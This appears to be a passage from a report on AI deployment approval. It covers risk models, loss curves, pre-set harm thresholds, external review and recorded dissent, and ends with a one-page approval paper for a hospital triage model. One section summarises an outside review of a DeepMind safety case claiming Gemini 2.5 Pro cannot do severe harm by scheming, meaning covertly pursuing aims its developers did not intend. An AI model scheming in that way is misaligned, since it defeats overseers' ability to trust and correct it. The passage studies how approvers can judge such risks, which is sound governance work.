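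Barrett and colleagues did not test the diagram on executives, and they recommend randomised trials run by people who did not help design it. They also advise describing a risk as a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm. Giving both figures, however, would be less likely to make approvers too cautious.

### Scenarios, loss curves and thresholds

A safety case is an argument that a risk is acceptable, but it may not estimate how large the risk is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers provide this estimate with a risk model, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm and assigns them a likelihood and a severity.

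Suppose 2,000 of the hospital's patients a year have a life-threatening condition, the triage model marks 5% of them as fit to go home, and a nurse misses 20% of those errors. The hospital would wrongly send home 20 of these patients a year (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.2). This scenario accounts for the nurse's checks, which a test of the model alone does not.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models. Each combines the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage done. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A computer then drew values from the ranges many times to find the spread of possible totals. The team also used language models to simulate the experts, which is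 much cheaper. The simulated experts predicted less risk and expressed less uncertainty than the human ones, and an approver might mistake their greater certainty for better knowledge. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

A risk model can produce a loss curve, which shows the chance that harm will exceed each possible level. Barrett and colleagues suggest showing executives a similar curve, though they acknowledge their own analysis could not produce one. The table gives points on two loss curves for the triage model, before any check by a nurse. Both curves use the same clean test of 1,000 cases and differ only in which failure rates the statistician considered plausible before the test.

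| Severe failures a year | Chance of more than this, if all rates seemed equally plausible | Chance of more than this, if rates near zero seemed more plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 61% | 32% |
| 200 | 37% | 16% |
| 600 | 5% | 1% |

Statisticians commonly use both starting points (the second is the Jeffreys prior), but the probability of more than 200 severe failures is over twice as high under one as under the other. Printing only one curve would therefore give false precision. Either curve would still show an approver that "no severe failures" does not mean no risk.

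*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where twenty-two experts discussed such problems. They doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when data are scarce, since the detail can create a false sense of accuracy. Collecting expert estimates takes time and money, and nobody can check forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes against past cases. But risk models with different estimates of total harm may still point to the same best remedy. For example, a nurse who catches 80% of the triage model's severe failures removes the same share of them whichever curve is right.

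Before anyone sees the results, an organisation can also decide how much harm it will tolerate. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare developers' risk models with thresholds fixed in advance. They credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. However, engineers in those industries can specify how most parts fail, and AI developers can't. Jackson and colleagues note that AI companies' own thresholds are mostly qualitative. People can easily disagree, for example, about whether a result shows "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon.

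A limit set early is harder to relax quietly, but an executive with the power to change it can still do so. JPMorgan's chief executive, for example, raised the bank's risk limit by email when staff asked.

A strict limit can also keep out safe systems. If the hospital tolerates at most 20 severe failures in 200,000 uses, it needs about 30,000 test cases without a severe failure to show that a model qualifies. Without that evidence, it would reject a model that never fails as well as a dangerous one. The hospital could instead decide beforehand that a nurse must check every patient before discharge until a test shows that the model meets the limit.

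### A second report, recorded dissent and access to testers

Some remedies change who speaks to the approver, which may help when the team writing the approval paper wants to launch. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what outside reviewers found in a Google DeepMind safety case. In that safety case, the company argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

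The six reviewers noticed that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also disputed the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. In 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any concealment. The reviewers considered DeepMind's tests only weak evidence of what the model could do in real use.

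Each reviewer spent about a day a week for three months on one round of comments, and together they spent four person-months. Many launch schedules don't leave that much time for review. A narrower review can be quicker. SecureBio delivered its final report on biological risks 18 days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

The DeepMind review is good evidence that outsiders can find gaps, but not that approvers decide better once they know about those gaps. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they couldn't tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy.

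A second report can also make an organisation too cautious. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of dangerous faults and wrongly object to 10% of sound systems. If they work independently, together they will miss only 9% of the faults, but 19% of the sound systems will receive at least one objection. The second reviewer will catch fewer additional faults if both use the developer's test cases, because they may then miss the same ones.

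Recording dissent is less work, since it takes a few lines. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist that reviewers of safety cases can use to check whether dissenting expert views are "represented or smoothed away". It also proposes that approvers write down what they understand themselves, what they take on trust and why, and what they don't understand. For each gap, they state whether the decision depends on it. The hospital's approver might write: "I don't know how the model calculates urgency, but my decision doesn't depend on that. It does depend on whether nurses will keep checking carefully, which I also don't know."

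The method has been tried only on paper, using a fictional robotics company and a book's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its designers wrote tests of an approver's understanding, but nobody took them. The best argument for recording dissent still comes from failures such as Challenger, where the officials who gave final approval never heard the engineers' objection. But approvers might stop reading objections if every paper carried several.

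Giving approvers direct access to testers takes perhaps an hour of everyone's time. Haddon-Cave argues that operators and maintainers know most about a system, and cites senior executives who told an earlier rail inquiry that the value of employees' input had surprised them. This evidence is anecdotal, and a confident tester may persuade an approver of something the data don't support. But in a conversation the approver can ask for bad news, and in the original MUM experiment asking was enough to get nearly everyone to deliver it.

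### The triage model on one page

The approval paper below applies these ideas instead of stating that the model is "96% accurate". It assumes that half of the 200,000 patients attend clinics with typed notes, and that staff can recognise the rare type of patient on arrival. When patients of that type are excluded, the model made 35 errors in 950 test cases.

| Line | What the paper states | Failure it guards against |
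|---|---|---|
| Decision | Use the model for one year at clinics with typed notes, for about 95,000 patients. Nurses assess the rare type without it, and check everyone else before discharge. The checks take about 2,000 hours. | The summary drops the conditions, and approval of one use becomes approval of all |
| Likely outcome | About 3,500 misjudged patients (2,500 to 4,800). Nurses working alone misjudge about 7,600. | "96% accurate" hides the number of people and the alternative |
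| Bad outcome | The test found no severe failures, but there could still be up to about 300 a year before the nurses' check. | The approver reads "none found" as "none will happen" |
| Not tested | Dictated notes, new clinics, and how carefully nurses check once they are used to the model. | Nobody measures a risk, and nobody notices the gap |
| Strength of evidence | 950 of our own records from last year. The risk team found 14 errors in 300 records that it chose itself. Two doctors disagreed about urgency in 6% of cases. | The summary drops how well supported the figures are |
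| Limit set before the test | At most 20 severe failures a year. The test was too small to show this, so the nurses' check is compulsory. | Someone relaxes the standard after seeing the result |
| Dissent | One tester would first run the model alongside the nurses for three months: "People stop checking a tool that is usually right." | Staff know of a doubt but don't pass it on |
| What would reverse approval | Pause if nurses catch more than five severe failures in a month. Retest after any change to the model or the notes. | The approver relies on a "low risk" rating after the reasons for it have gone |

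The lines on untested conditions and reversal resemble a proposal for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a summary of the evidence state which tasks and conditions it covers and which changes call for restrictions or new tests.

Most of the page uses results that the testers already have, but the risk team's 300 records require extra work. If a doctor needs five minutes to settle the right answer for each record, all 300 will take 25 hours. Nobody has tested this page on approvers.

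The line on the bad outcome could make an approver too cautious, because it gives only an upper limit. If the hospital knows how many patients with life-threatening conditions its nurses now send home, it should add that number.

The limit for pausing balances the risk of missing a dangerous model against the risk of stopping a sound one. If the model would cause 20 severe failures a year and the nurses caught them all, bad luck alone would trigger a pause about one year in twelve. If the true figure were 120 a year, there would be a 93% chance of a pause after the first month. Both calculations depend on nurses noticing the failures, which the dissenting tester doubts.

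An approver can still read the whole page and drop the nurses' check to save 2,000 hours. The limit and the dissent wouldn't prevent that, but they would make it hard to say afterwards that nobody had warned of the risk.
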